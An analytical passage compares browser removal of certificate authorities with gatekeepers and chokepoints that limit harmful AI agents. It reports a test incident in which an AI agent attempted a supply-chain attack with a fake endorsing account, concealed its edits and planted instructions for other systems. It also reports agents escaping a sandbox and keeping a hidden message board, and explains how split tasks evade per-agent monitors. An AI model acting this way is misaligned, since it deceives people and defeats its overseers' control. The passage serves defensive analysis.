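Authorities also depend on browsers more than browsers depend on any one authority. A website can switch authorities without its visitors noticing, but it can't make those visitors change browsers. Even Symantec, with a third of the market, lost browsers' trust. After Entrust was removed, it arranged to supply certificates through another authority, SSL.com, according to Cloudflare. When Google limited each authority to two root certificates, the top-level certificates on which all its others depend, DigiCert planned to move its customers to two newer roots well before the deadline.

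A strict browser could still lose users to a laxer one if its warnings annoyed them, much as an AI provider can lose customers by refusing requests. Browser makers reduce this pressure when they act together. Chromium describes the removal of Symantec as a cross-browser consensus, and both Google and Mozilla stopped trusting new Entrust certificates. When all the main browsers reject a site's certificate, the site's owner has to replace it, and users gain little by switching browsers.

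### The formula for a network of routes

Where a network combines free choice with compulsory checks, find its system threshold by taking the lowest threshold on each route from the request to its effect, and then the highest of these values:

T(system) = max over all routes *R* of (min of Tᵢ over the agents *i* on *R*)

This formula reduces to the one for free choice when each route consists of one agent, and to the one for unanimity when the only route passes through every agent.

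Suppose two agents, with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, can each prepare a purchase but must send it to a payment agent with a threshold of 0.3.

| Route | Thresholds | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Strict agent, then payment agent | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Permissive agent, then payment agent | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.3 |

The system threshold is 0.3. Adding a hundred permissive agents would not change it, because every route passes through the payment agent and so has a minimum of at most 0.3. Lowering the permissive agent's threshold from 0.9 to 0.4 would not change it either, but lowering the payment agent's threshold to 0.1 would lower the system's to 0.1. The strict payment agent sets the limit because it is a chokepoint, without which this would be a weakest-link system.

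If the permissive agent gains a way to pay without the payment agent, the new route has a minimum of 0.9, and the system threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.9. The payment agent is just as strict, but anyone who wants to make a dangerous payment can bypass it.

Several agents may also share the gatekeeper position. If the permissive agent can choose among payment agents with thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the system's threshold is 0.6, because the gatekeepers themselves form a weakest-link system. Browsers are in a similar situation. A Chrome user depends on Google's list, but an attacker who will accept any victim can target users of the laxest browser. Unmitigated Risk points out that Microsoft trusted Fina when Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not, which left users of Windows and Microsoft's Edge browser vulnerable.

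Unlike the payment agent, a browser judges the certificate authority, because it usually can't tell whether the authority checked a site's identity properly. Removing an authority blocks every certificate from it. If three authorities have thresholds of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.6, removing the third lowers the system threshold from 0.6 to 0.1, without the browser having to recognise any false certificates.

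### Ways round the browser

Removing a certificate authority from a browser's trusted list may not block all of its certificates. Mozilla's first fix took DigiNotar's root certificate off its list of trusted roots. Mozilla's *Additional protection against fraudulent DigiNotar certificates* (2011) explains that browsers could still have accepted DigiNotar's certificates if another authority had signed for DigiNotar. Mozilla therefore released a second update that explicitly rejected the root and several certificates below it.

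The same kind of signature can extend a browser's trust to organisations that its maker never approved. In August 2026, Google told the authority SECOM that one of its new certificates had extended Chrome's trust, without permission, to authorities operated by another organisation, JPRS. SECOM's account suggests this was an oversight. Because SECOM was already trusted, it could extend that trust by itself, and Google could respond only after noticing.

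Other ways around Google's removal of Entrust are deliberate. Companies can keep trusting Entrust on their own computers, which affects only the people who use those computers. The removal did not apply to Chrome on iPhones, because Apple's policies prevent Chrome from using Google's list of trusted authorities there. A browser that nobody updates also keeps its old list.

### Chokepoints for AI agents

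Only some harmful acts by AI agents have to pass through a point that a strict organisation could control. A written guide to card fraud needs only a model that will write it, so no later gatekeeper can stop it. A fraudulent payment also needs a bank or card network to move the money.

| Harmful act | Possible gatekeeper | Possible way round |
|---|---|---|
| Paying with a stolen card | The bank that issued the card | None for that card, but the thief may have others |
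| Adding malicious code to a project | The maintainer who approves changes | Persuading people to run the code directly |
| Spreading a malicious software package | The registry that distributes packages | Offering it on another website |
| Opening private files | The service that issues credentials | Using a password that someone left exposed |

The card's issuer probably has the strongest position of the four, because the other gatekeepers can lose control through a single careless user. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, the agents found users' credentials online, so they didn't need anyone to issue new ones.

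Better identification would help all of these gatekeepers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* proposes standard identities for agents and registries of models, partly so that people can tell who is responsible for an agent's actions. A payment network could then suspend an agent that had caused trouble elsewhere. But such a registry would also need to stop a suspended agent from returning under a new name.

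### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, an AI agent gave a gatekeeper a real test by trying to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

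In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to solve its challenge through a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target uses. It studied the maintainers of an open-source project on GitHub and submitted a malicious change. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, the agent also created a second account, posed as another person and endorsed the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused to approve it.

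The maintainer succeeded because no change could enter the project without approval and because the code was available to inspect. The invented supporter supplied no real evidence, so a reviewer who counted endorsements would have been easier to fool than one who read the code.

The agent also tried routes that the maintainer could do nothing about. It sent files and messages directly to people to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code, and it tried to plant instructions where other automated systems might follow them. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, which stopped it from doing damage. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

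AISI had created unusual conditions. It had allowed internet access, turned off the filters that developers use to prevent misuse, and not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended task to solve the challenge. AISI could not establish when the agent understood it was dealing with real people. The incident is therefore an example of what a maintainer may have to resist, but we can't infer from it how often ordinary agents would do this.

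AISI warns that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance. If a maintainer caught 99% of malicious changes and an agent submitted 100 under different names, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 63%, assuming independent mistakes. A second, equally careful reviewer who made mistakes independently of the first would lower that chance to about 1%. But two AI reviewers might make the same mistakes, so a person or an isolated test of the code would probably add more protection than another copy of the same model.

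### Harmless parts at a strict gate

A gatekeeper can also pass a harmful task if it sees only one harmless-looking part, just as a strict model can contribute to a task split with a permissive one. Suppose a maintainer rejects any change with an apparent risk above 5%. An attacker submits three changes over several weeks:

1. The first lets the program read a settings file that contains passwords.
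2. The second sends error reports to an outside website.
3. The third adds the program's settings to its error reports.

If each of the three changes looks only 1% risky by itself, the maintainer accepts them all, even though together they make the program send passwords to the attacker. A single change that did the same thing might have looked 60% risky. Lowering the maintainer's threshold from 5% to 2% would not help. The maintainer needs to judge the third change together with the first two.

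A chokepoint gives its owner a chance to do this. Unlike the separate AI providers in a split task, the maintainer receives all three parts. But the maintainer has to remember the earlier parts, even if they came from accounts that seem unrelated, and check what the finished program does. Likewise, a bank that limits a card to $5,000 a week can catch ten $900 payments in a week by adding them up, though each would pass a check on its own.

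Anderson cites research by Makins and colleagues that found that monitoring agents one at a time fails against attacks of this kind. As far as he knows, all current monitoring methods work this way. A gatekeeper that knows little about any agent but sees the combined result may therefore be better able to catch these attacks than a monitor that reads everything one agent does.

The browser's certificate check also establishes only who controls a web address, not whether that person is honest, so a fraudulent shop can pass it with a valid certificate.

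### The costs of strict gatekeepers

Strict gatekeepers also turn away honest people. Suppose one in 1,000 changes submitted to a project is malicious, and the maintainer catches 99% of these but rejects 2% of the honest ones. The maintainer rejects about 20 honest changes for every malicious one. Similarly, Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned that sites would stop working in major browsers if they didn't replace their Symantec certificates, even though the fault was Symantec's.

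Veditz defended removing DigiNotar despite this harm. Nobody could identify all the false certificates, so Mozilla could not block only those, and he argued that leaving DigiNotar on the list would have endangered many more people than removing it harmed. His argument is good in an emergency but would be less convincing for a minor rule violation, where phased removal gives innocent customers time to switch to another authority.

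Another objection came from Ken Dawber, a reader of Mozilla's notice, who complained that Mozilla had acted as judge, jury and executioner and wanted an outside body to decide. Veditz replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. Being able to switch protects users, but a certificate authority can't choose which browsers people use to visit its customers' websites, and removal from a popular browser may end its business.

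Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) reserves decisions to Google's "sole discretion". A group of browser makers and certificate authorities limits this power somewhat by writing common minimum requirements, and under the policy no single organisation can grant exceptions to them. But Google can add stricter rules. According to Ristić, its 2025 rule on separate certificates stops an authority from using a root on Chrome's list for purposes such as secure email or signing software, even though these don't involve Chrome's connections to websites. Similarly, a company that controlled payments for AI agents could start by blocking fraud and later make rules that favoured its own agents.

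Competition from other networks limits a gatekeeper's power, but it also lets dangerous agents avoid a strict gatekeeper by switching networks. Shared minimum rules, published reasons for decisions and appeals to an outside body could restrain gatekeepers without giving dangerous agents that escape, although an appeal might be too slow in an emergency like the DigiNotar breach.

A single gatekeeper is also a single point of failure. When OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox through the package service, before the attack on Hugging Face, everyone who relied on that service for containment lost that protection at the same time. Anderson reports that the agents also used filenames in the service as a hidden message board. OpenAI once cleared the board without detecting it, and the agents eventually set it up again.

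A gatekeeper also has to stay strict. If the payment agent in the earlier example loosened its threshold from 0.3 to 0.8, the whole system's threshold would immediately rise to 0.8, because the permissive agent in front of it had never needed a strict threshold of its own. Google's policy helps by raising its requirements over time and removing root certificates whose keys are more than 15 years old, so an authority can't rely indefinitely on an old approval.
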